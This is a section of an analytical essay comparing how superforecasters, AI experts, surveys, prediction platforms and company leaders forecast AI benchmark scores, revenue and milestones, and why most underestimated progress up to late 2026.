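All four of the XPT's AI results come from one period of fast progress. Other people have forecast AI before and since, from a few months to several years ahead, and many of their questions have now resolved. Few of these tests compared superforecasters with domain experts, but they can still show whether forecasters usually underestimate AI progress, and on which kinds of question.

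### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. About 21% of them, 352 people, replied. She asked them about 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, beating the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* and writing a high-school history essay. For each milestone, they estimated the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible.

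Two reviewers scored the answers in 2023, and neither found a clear bias. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, judged six of the median dates too early and six too late. Only *Angry Birds* fell outside the researchers' 90% range, because they had been 90% sure that AI would have won by then. The reviewer for Rethink Priorities estimated that the answers implied AI would reach about nine milestones by February 2023, and judged that it had reached ten. He gave the researchers a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner.

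The researchers therefore judged the overall pace well but were less good at telling which milestones would come first. Someone who gave all 32 milestones a 31% chance, the share that had happened, would also have scored 0.21. The reviewer rounded many of the researchers' probabilities down, which made their score somewhat worse.

The Rethink Priorities reviewer's rulings also involved a lot of judgment. He did not count the history essay as achieved, because the AI essays he could find had earned poor marks, while Alexander counted it as achieved in 2023. The reviewer's 90% range for the number of milestones achieved was 7 to 15. Seven would mean that the researchers had been slightly too optimistic, and 15 that they had badly underestimated progress.

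The wording of the question also affected the answers. The researchers gave a median of ten years when asked how long it would take for AI to have an even chance of writing a top-forty song, but they gave only a 27.5% chance when asked how likely such a song was within ten years.

Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022, and about 740 researchers replied. This time, Alexander found that nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. As with the XPT's Olympiad question, part of that result was guaranteed. He scored the survey about a year after it closed, before any of the median dates had arrived, so no milestone could yet have come late.

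The size of the error is better evidence. The researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. If they had given all 32 milestones a 10% chance of arriving that soon, only about three should have done so. Some of the nine had happened before the survey. For example, an AI beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. Alexander wondered whether they had taken such items for trick questions, so he looked separately at five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey. The researchers had put these four to ten years away. Because one model reached all five, they amount to little more than one large surprise.

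The 2022 survey also makes the 2016 result look more like luck. In the six years between the surveys, the median milestone date moved three years later. Alexander suspects that many researchers pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem and give roughly the same number whenever they are asked. Someone who always answered "seven years" would have been right about an essay-writing AI in 2016 but badly wrong in 2022.

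The researchers reacted to what followed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in the next survey, a year later, their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier.

### Professional forecasters on MATH and MMLU

Steinhardt's forecasting contest began in August 2021. He offered prizes to forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, and asked for the best scores on MATH and MMLU at the end of June in each of the next four years. The first answers came after ten months:

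| Benchmark | Score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The forecasters had thought a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely, as Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper write in the blog Planned Obsolescence. Google released the 50% result on the day the question closed. A day's delay would have changed the answer a great deal, which is a reason not to read too much into the exact size of the miss. The forecasters did much better on two tests of computer vision. They were about two points too low on recognising actions in videos and four points too high on classifying images altered to fool the model.

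In 2021 Steinhardt, an expert who co-created both benchmarks, was further off than the forecasters. He wrote at the time that the MATH forecasts predicted faster progress than he expected, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected even slower progress than he did. This is the reverse of the XPT result a year later, but the evidence is only one expert's published remarks and his impression of his colleagues' views.

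Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts in mid-2022 for the scores a year later. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, so both were near the middle of his predicted range. Two good forecasts by one person prove little about experts in general, but they show that somebody could forecast these benchmarks well soon after the 2022 jump, using the same public information that the XPT's participants had.

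### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, with time horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) compares each of these results with the crowd's final forecast. The results were spread evenly over the crowd's percentiles, which suggests no overall bias.

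The spread was even because the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. It also slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' share prices, although that could have been chance.

The overestimates are weak evidence about AI. As Prieto points out, some of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and a six-month count of new papers may depend on conference deadlines. The benchmark questions are the most similar to the XPT's, and on those the crowd erred in the same direction as the XPT's participants. Most of the questions closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the tournament provides little evidence about the years since.

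Metaculus uses a log score. Higher is better, and a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. The crowd averaged 0.70 on these questions, compared with 2.17 on all Metaculus questions about quantities. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or the tournament's questions may have been harder, or forecasters may have put less effort into them. Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, answering together, averaged 1.77 on an earlier and smaller set of AI questions, with no sign of bias, so difficulty probably varies a lot between sets.

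### The one-year survey for 2025

The best results come from a survey that the organisation AI Digest ran around the start of 2025, asking where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts of 421 people, most of whom came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were all closer to the result than a forecast of no change would have been:

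| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |

RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems, and a score of 1 matches human experts. Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions.

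The Cybench forecast of 62% was 20 points too low, partly because the organisers gave respondents the wrong starting score. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, they told respondents the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The rise in log-odds that takes 35% to 62% would take 45% to about 71%, so the wrong starting score could explain nearly half of the error.

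The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. Some respondents argued that scores rise quickly in the middle of the curve, and they expected this score to keep rising almost to its ceiling of around 90%.

Outside the benchmarks, the record was mixed. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Here too, the survey had given respondents an old baseline, $4.7 billion, when a better figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. They expected revenue to reach 3.4 times the baseline, which would be about $22 billion using the better figure, still far too low. They overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

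Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar split between technical and social questions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that one forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote in 2021. According to Nardo, the technical predictions, such as chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, held up much better than those about politics and culture.

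Almost three-quarters of the survey's respondents reported some experience in AI, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Most were neither superforecasters nor senior researchers, so the survey can't be used to judge between the XPT's two groups. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others and were slightly less accurate, though the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

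### Whether a shorter window explains the better result

These respondents forecast one year ahead, while the XPT's participants forecast about 20 months ahead on the benchmarks and almost three years ahead on the Olympiad. Someone who expects half the true rate of progress will predict that a milestone one year away will take two years and that one three years away will take six. The same mistake could therefore look minor in a one-year survey and serious in the XPT.

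But other forecasters have made errors even over short periods. Hypermind's forecasters underestimated the MATH score ten months ahead by 37 points, and the researchers whom Grace surveyed in 2022 failed to predict milestones that were three months away. In the Metaculus tournament, Prieto found no difference in accuracy between questions that closed less than a year ahead and those that closed about two years ahead. That comparison leaves out the 42 questions without clear answers, which presumably include many of those with the longest time spans.

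The timing of the 2025 survey probably helped more. In December 2024, OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and made it obvious that reasoning models were improving fast. Respondents who took this into account were extrapolating from a change they had just seen, whereas the Hypermind forecasters had to predict one before it happened. Steinhardt was in a similar position in mid-2022, just after the jump on MATH, and his one-year forecasts also did well.

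Luck could also explain some of it, because scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together, so they amount to far fewer than five independent questions.

### The same questions for experts and superforecasters

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey, fixes several of the XPT's weaknesses. The XPT had only about 30 AI experts, while *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. LEAP's second round of questions included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Participants answer new questions every month or so, often giving their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts, and the organisers can repeat a question later to see who has changed their mind.

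In the first three rounds, superforecasters and experts mostly agreed. Where they differed, superforecasters usually expected a little less progress, as in the XPT. Drug discovery was an exception, with superforecasters expecting AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of the sales of recently approved US drugs in 2040 and experts expecting 25%. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, so the experts' usually higher numbers do not come from one profession.

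Outcomes soon exceeded several forecasts. The first clear case was LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

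A reader of that post noted that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 about one time in twenty. The question also counts the best score by any model, which makes a lucky high score more likely. But later results make luck an unlikely explanation. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, or eight problems. A model with a 14% success rate would solve at least eight less than once in a thousand tries.

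Scores on FrontierMath rose just as fast. The median expert in LEAP's first rounds expected a best score of 75% by the end of 2030, and 23% of experts expected at least 90%. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. He reports that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026, though corrections to the answer key in June may account for some of the rise.

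At least one of LEAP's apparent underestimates may have come from a low baseline rather than from low expectations of AI's growth. The organisers asked how much of Americans' work AI would assist, and showed panellists a baseline of 2% of working hours. The economists who produced that estimate later revised it, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1% for November 2024. Todd reports that most panellists expected about 4% by the end of 2025 and that the result was 5.7%. A panellist who expected the share to double would have forecast 4% from the first baseline, which was too low, and about 8% from the second, which would have been too high.

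By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress on every AI milestone:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Year the 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 | See below |
| Year AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 | Rough parity by July 2026 |

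A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures it mainly on software tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the forecasts in the first two rows. Panellists made them between 20 April and 11 May 2026, using a best result of 1.5 hours as the baseline. On 8 May METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth panellists expected for the whole year had therefore happened before the survey closed.

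METR's later measurements suggest that the eight-hour forecasts were also too late. In November 2026 it reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon had grown at that pace from May, it would have passed eight hours around October. Todd's estimate was more cautious. In October he thought the horizon was on track to reach six hours by the end of the year. That pace, a doubling roughly every eight months, would still bring it to eight hours in spring 2027, before either group's median date. METR's November report also gave the best public models a horizon of up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks, but that figure is for 50% success, so it doesn't directly test the 80% forecasts.

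Superforecasters were closer than experts on this question, but both groups were probably too slow. The superforecasters had changed their minds more in the preceding months. In 2025, LEAP's organisers asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards rank at level 7 and electricity at level 8, and they repeated the question nine months later. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels to 7.89, and the experts' rose by 0.20 to 8.06.

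The third row of the table shows when the LEAP panellists expected an AI model to do better on ForecastBench than a group of superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July several models were statistically level with the superforecasters, though none was clearly better. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in a single exercise in 2024, while the models kept improving. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Both groups' dates could still be right until AI clearly wins, but parity within months of the LEAP forecasts makes 2030 look too late.

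### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. LEAP's organisers asked for the probability that AI would solve another or substantially assist in solving it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

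On 20 November 2026, about 14 months after that survey closed, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. OpenAI had announced a solution to another of the seven in September.

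All the groups gave about the same number, so the result shows that they shared an error but can't be used to rank them. It is more useful for comparing individuals, since a quarter of the experts had given at least 50% by 2030, while another quarter had given 10% or less.

Some of the low forecasts may have reflected the prize's rules more than doubts about AI's mathematical ability. Many panellists who gave low numbers pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which they thought nearly ruled out 2027. Someone who expected AI to find a proof in 2026 could therefore still have given a low probability.

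AI researchers had been further off. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Both groups in LEAP did better than that, but only by a few percentage points.

### Help with dangerous biology

In a 2025 biosecurity study, the Forecasting Research Institute found another error shared by superforecasters and biology experts. It asked both groups when AI would become skilled enough to help people cause an outbreak. Both expected this to happen in the future, but a test showed that a model had already reached that level. Epoch AI says the participants drastically underestimated how much AI could help, and links this to the 30% forecast for OpenAI's weapons rating, where respondents also doubted that a model could give much help to people with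 only basic training.

The participants misjudged what existing models could do, as the researchers in the 2022 survey had done with poker. This error differs from a poor forecast of MATH or the Olympiad, and skill at extending trends would not have corrected it. A quick test of current models, or a briefing from someone who had run one, might have corrected it.

### Company leaders

In October 2026 Todd checked several groups' forecasts against about 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that experts had done better but still expected it to be too slow. Company leaders were the main exception, since he found them slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading their predictions for six months from now as predictions for six to 18 months from now.

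Forecasts of AI revenue were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of exceptionally fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. On most other measures, progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Todd, like most forecasters, had correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by this date.

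AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a stricter count, and its results are much less favorable to the optimists. It lists 11 prominent public predictions, five of which had been settled by September. Four had failed, including three from company leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI writing 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of that year. The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists. The only successful prediction was of a gold medal at the 2025 Olympiad.

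These two verdicts are compatible. Todd counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a small error, while the Ledger records it as a miss. The samples also differ, because the Ledger records the loudest predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most. Neither can produce a Brier score, because leaders usually make predictions without giving probabilities. A superforecaster who gave 30% to each of the five settled predictions would have scored well on the four that failed, while a leader certain of all five would have scored very badly.

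Leaders also have an advantage in short-term forecasts because they can see models that their companies have not yet released, so some of their six-month forecasts may be closer to early announcements. They have a strong motive to exaggerate, too, since investors and recruits are listening. Todd's correction for delay was made in hindsight, from a single period in which progress sped up. The leaders' biggest prediction, which Murphy and colleagues report, is human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. It is still unresolved, and most of LEAP's experts reject those dates.

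## Why both groups expected slower AI progress

An explanation has to account for why both groups expected too little progress on the four AI questions and why superforecasters expected less than experts did. Some explanations cover only one of these. For instance, bad timing may help explain the shared error but not the gap between the groups, because all the forecasts closed on the same day.

### Base rates

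Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and adjust it for the specific case. To forecast whether a country will have a coup next year, they might note that similar countries have one about every 50 years and start at 2%. This works well for rare events whose causes change slowly. When a process is speeding up, the past frequency is too low, and including more history makes it even lower.

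Forecasters would have got a much higher base rate for AI progress from recent benchmark scores than from the field's history of failed promises. One XPT superforecaster, who worried about AI more than most, recalled that many others saw recent progress as the kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. People had been saying for some 75 years that human-level AI was about 30 years away. Sceptics also remembered that the internet had added less to economic growth than its enthusiasts had predicted.

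Participants who did look at measured trends often assumed those trends would slow. One XPT question was about how efficiently developers could train an image classifier to the standard of AlexNet, a 2012 model. By 2019 the computing power needed had fallen by a factor of 44. In notes that Hadshar quotes, one team thought this rate would be hard to sustain because "such levels usually revert to the mean", though it added that the technology was still young. The superforecasters' forecasts for 2024 and 2030 imply that efficiency would improve by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 a year, and the experts' imply 1.4 to 1.7, compared with 1.7 a year from 2012 to 2019.

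People who followed AI closely made the same adjustment. Todd writes that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or fall back to the old one, so his forecasts were often halfway between them. Suppose some measure of ability doubles every year on the old trend and every six months on the new one. After two years, it will have risen fourfold on the old trend or sixteenfold on the new one. A forecaster who predicts an eightfold rise will be wrong by a factor of two whichever trend continues. That forecast is sensible if both trends seem equally likely, but it will look biased against AI if the fast one continues.

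### Spending on training runs

Larger training runs and better algorithms drove much of AI's progress, so a person who expected little growth in either would probably expect benchmark scores to rise slowly. Hadshar compared the XPT's forecasts of both with the inputs to a model that Epoch AI released in May 2023 to estimate when AI would transform the economy:

| Input | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
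|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% | 34% to 91% |
| Yearly gain in training efficiency | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 1.6 to 4.5 times |

The growth rates in the second row are less comparable than they look. Epoch AI's range is an extrapolation that drew on research that came out after the tournament closed. The XPT's rates are averages from 2024 to 2050. If spending rose tenfold by 2030 and then stayed flat, it would grow by an average of 9% a year over that period, which is within both groups' ranges. One team wrote that training costs seemed "stuck in the $10M figure", and the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for 2024 is already 3.5 times that. The superforecasters seem to have expected a few years of growth followed by a long plateau.

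Both groups had reasons to expect a slowdown. Under an earlier spending trend, the largest training run of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, but GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. By 2023 or 2024, the same trend would have reached $200 billion, more than the total budgets of even the biggest companies. Participants were right to reject it, but a wide range of growth rates lay between that trend and a plateau, including all of Epoch AI's.

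Some of their technical arguments were weaker. In 2022 DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. One team inferred that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla and that developers would use less computing power in the near term. However, DeepMind's result was about how to divide a given amount of computing power between model size and data, so a developer with enough text could follow it and still use far more computing power.

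OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than five months after the forecasts closed. The leaked estimate of its training cost, $63 million, was almost twice the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024, slightly above the experts' median, and about six times the level at which spending had supposedly stalled. That rise is faster than the top of Epoch AI's range, although one leaked figure can't establish a growth rate. The superforecaster who worried about AI later wrote that the tournament's sceptics expected the largest training run of 2030 to cost $100 million, less than twice GPT-4's reported cost.

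Some participants also misjudged demand. They expected little profit from larger runs, and one team raised the possibility in its notes that the recent spending was "just researchers showing off". By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of more than $100 billion. That gave companies a strong reason to keep spending, even though revenue is not profit. Other participants had foreseen the continued spending, pointing to competition between wealthy companies and to new ways of making money from AI.

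On this question, debate may have made the experts' forecasts worse. By the same superforecaster's account, the AI specialists' forecast, apparently for 2030, fell from $10 billion to $180 million during the discussions. If spending grew from $60 million in 2023 at the rates in Epoch AI's range, it would reach about $470 million to $5.6 billion by 2030. The original forecast is above that range by a factor of 1.8, and the revised forecast is below it by a factor of 2.6. Very few AI specialists may have answered, so one or two people could have caused most of the change.

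If knowledge of these inputs explained the gap between the groups, the experts should have been closer than the superforecasters to Epoch AI's numbers. They were only slightly closer, and Hadshar's expert figures are a weak test because about a third of these experts worked in fields other than AI or existential risk.

Low forecasts of spending and efficiency explain at most part of both groups' doubts about AI. With the superforecasters' numbers as inputs, Epoch AI's model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI (AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year) by 2070. When asked for that probability directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75%. The experts' figures were 65% and 16%. Both groups evidently doubted that more computing power and better algorithms would be enough to produce transformative AI, and superforecasters doubted it more.

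### Benchmark curves

Todd also admits that he underrated small gains at the bottom of a benchmark. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, since the model solves twice as many problems as before in both cases. Someone who misses this extends the trend in percentage points instead of log-odds, and so expects too little progress when scores are low.

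This mistake fits the 2021 forecasts better than it fits the XPT's. The best score on MATH was 7% in 2021 and 50% by July 2022. A forecaster who added another 43 points would have expected more than 90% within a year, so the experts who forecast 80% for 2024 must have expected progress to slow down.

Even a correct extrapolation of the 2025 trend would have been too low for 2026. The best FrontierMath score rose from 24% to about 41% during 2025. At the same pace in log-odds, it would have reached about 55% by September 2026, but the actual score was 94%. The corrections to the answer key in June probably explain part of the difference, but progress also seems to have sped up, which no extrapolation from the 2025 curve would have predicted.

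### Forecasts that closed before ChatGPT

The XPT closed too early for its participants to react to ChatGPT or GPT-4, and forecasters who saw that news changed their minds. By August 2023, the Metaculus crowd gave a 50% chance that MMLU scores in 2024 would pass a level to which the XPT's superforecasters had given only 5%. The XPT's earlier closing date therefore explains a good part of the error on that benchmark. It can't fully explain why forecasters expected slower AI progress, because LEAP's panellists knew about ChatGPT and its successors and still expected too little on several benchmarks.

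### Experts and their own fields

Experts may expect more change in their own field than outsiders do, regardless of how much actually happens. That would fit the climate questions, where the Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts' greater optimism made them less accurate. If specialists in every field tend to expect progress, whether they look well informed or naive will depend on how fast their field moves.

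Superforecasters leaned the same way in their own field, forecasting. Good Judgment quotes the institute's description of them as "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting. On ForecastBench they gave AI an earlier date than the experts did, and probably a more accurate one. They may have known more about the subject, but insiders can be surprised too. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He thinks that was probably true at the time, but he had also suspected that language models were the wrong tool. By August 2026 AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament, and he judged them close to the best humans.

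The experts' lead on each of the four AI questions gives a rough way to look for specific knowledge. Someone who understood particular benchmarks well should be far ahead on some and about level on others. Someone who was just more optimistic about AI would be ahead by a similar amount on all of them. If both groups' forecasts followed bell curves, their tail probabilities show how far each result lay above the group's median, in standard deviations of its forecast:

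| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.32 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| MMLU | 1.46 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| QuALITY | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Olympiad | 2.00 | 1.37 | 0.63 |

The experts' forecasts were higher than the superforecasters' by a similar amount each time, about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so the experts were probably more accurate because of one belief about the overall pace of AI. That belief may still have rested on knowledge, such as how reliably larger models had outperformed smaller ones, but four related results aren't enough to tell.

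Career choice makes it harder to tell how much of the experts' expectations came from their expertise. Suppose one student in five expects AI to transform the world, and these students are four times as likely as the others to go into AI. Half of the people entering the field would then expect a transformation before they had learned anything about it. The XPT probably added to this effect, since many of its experts had ties to effective altruism. Superforecasters were also selected, for their accuracy on mostly geopolitical questions, where expecting little change is often correct.

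Researchers could measure the effect of selection by asking people for forecasts when they enter a field and again several years later. If newcomers are already as optimistic as veterans, experience in the field isn't the source of the optimism. Researchers could also ask AI specialists about climate technology and climate specialists about AI, to learn whether experts are optimistic about technology in general or only about their own.

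The most useful questions would be about developments that insiders have reason to think will come late, because a knowledgeable expert should give these lower probabilities than an outsider would, while someone who merely leans toward progress would give higher ones. LEAP has one question where experts were more cautious than superforecasters. They expected AI-discovered drugs to make up a smaller share of sales in 2040, so the question can't be scored for many years.

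### The superforecasters' defence

Much of the superforecasters' caution was reasonable given what they knew in 2022. Little happened on many of the 38 questions, so low probabilities scored well on those. The superforecasters needed a good reason to treat AI differently, and by several accounts they seldom heard one in the debates.

The superforecaster who worried about AI thought he knew as much about its risks as any of the experts he met. He believed AI was underhyped but had little evidence he could put into words. His main success was with someone who found it very mysterious how an AI could understand cause and effect. He pointed this person to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causation, and the problem then seemed more solvable. He suspected that the same person had similar doubts that nobody had addressed. One expert remembered the debates more favorably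 and thought they had persuaded quite a few people to raise their estimates of risk, partly by clearing up misreadings of the questions.

Karger and colleagues found that neither group changed the other's views much on the long-run risks, and the tournament's format may help explain why. Participants spread their arguments over 59 questions for almost three months, but one superforecaster felt that discussion had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. Superforecasters also outnumbered the experts, which may have put mild pressure on the experts to conform.

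An argument should change people's minds only if they would be less likely to hear it if its conclusion were false. People who had joined a movement already worried about AI would probably have warned about it either way, so superforecasters had reason to discount their warnings. But discounting the warnings did not give superforecasters a strong reason to expect slow progress. They gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. A forecast of 10% would have worsened their Brier score by 0.01 if no AI had won gold, but improved it by 0.14 because one did. The higher forecast was the better choice for anyone who thought the chance was above about 6%.

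### A million forecasts on other subjects

A much larger study suggests that caution about technology is usually right. Michael Gilead's team at Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. The forecasts covered ten years and twelve subject areas, over periods from hours to years. PNAS published the results in October 2026, after a preprint titled *The knowability of the future*.

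Events with a forecast probability of p% happened about p% of the time, according to the abstract quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). The team also found systematic errors in "highly consequential areas". According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), these errors were forecasts that were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for events involving elections. AI is not listed separately, and the team presumably counted most AI questions under technology.

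The error on technology is the opposite of the XPT's error on AI, but the two may involve different kinds of question. Many technology questions ask whether a company will release a product or a regulator will approve one by a deadline, and such plans often slip. The XPT asked for the best score by any AI in the world, which a single laboratory could raise. On earlier Metaculus questions about AI, the crowd similarly expected too many developments to happen by their deadlines, but its forecasts of benchmark scores were too low.

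Forecasters can also be well calibrated across a million forecasts and still be far off on AI. If one question in 50 was about AI and the forecasts for those questions were ten percentage points too low, the overall average would be off by only 0.2 points. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), a study of 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, found that calibration depends a good deal on the subject. On Kalshi, four things accounted for 87.3% of the variation in calibration: the time left on the contract, the subject, the interaction between the two, and the size of the trade.

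If this study had existed in 2022, the XPT's participants would have had a reason to lower their forecasts for technology in general. Lowering them would have made their climate forecasts more accurate and their AI forecasts less accurate.

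## What short-term accuracy says about longer timelines

The experts forecast the AI results of 2024 and 2025 better than the superforecasters did, and they also thought AI far more dangerous in the long run. Hadshar reports that in 2022 the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, counting a population below 5,000 as extinction. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. The experts' figure deserves more weight if accuracy about 2025 is evidence of accuracy about 2100, which depends on how much the two kinds of forecast have in common.

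### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This weakens one argument for the lower figure, that good forecasters tend to be less worried. In the tournament, the more accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others. But the result is little evidence about whether accuracy on AI questions is related to worry, because most of the 38 questions were about other subjects. Suppose accuracy on the four AI questions was correlated with higher estimates of AI risk, while accuracy on the other 34 was unrelated to either. Averaging accuracy over all 38 would then shrink the correlation by about two-thirds.

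Opposite patterns on AI and climate technology could also cancel out. The experts, who gave higher estimates of risk, were more accurate on AI, while the superforecasters, who gave lower ones, were more accurate on climate technology.

Luck hides correlations too, because lucky guesses about the price of hydrogen have nothing to do with beliefs about extinction. If the risk estimates themselves contain no random error, the effect is

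observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of the variation in accuracy scores that comes from lasting differences in skill. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 questions to tell accurate forecasters from lucky ones. If 100 questions give a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.3 would look like this:

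| Questions answered | Reliability | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 38 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If everyone had answered all 38 questions, the institute would probably have detected a true correlation of 0.3. But participants only had to answer a random selection of them, and with ten answers each, the institute would more likely than not have missed it.

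The two sides' short-run forecasts may also have been too similar for scores to distinguish them. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when it will be a long time before they can be proved wrong. Another possibility is that the worried participants expected danger only from much more capable AI, so they had no reason to forecast anything unusual for 2024. Under either explanation, scores from 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence about who is right about 2100.

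### How far a good record carries over

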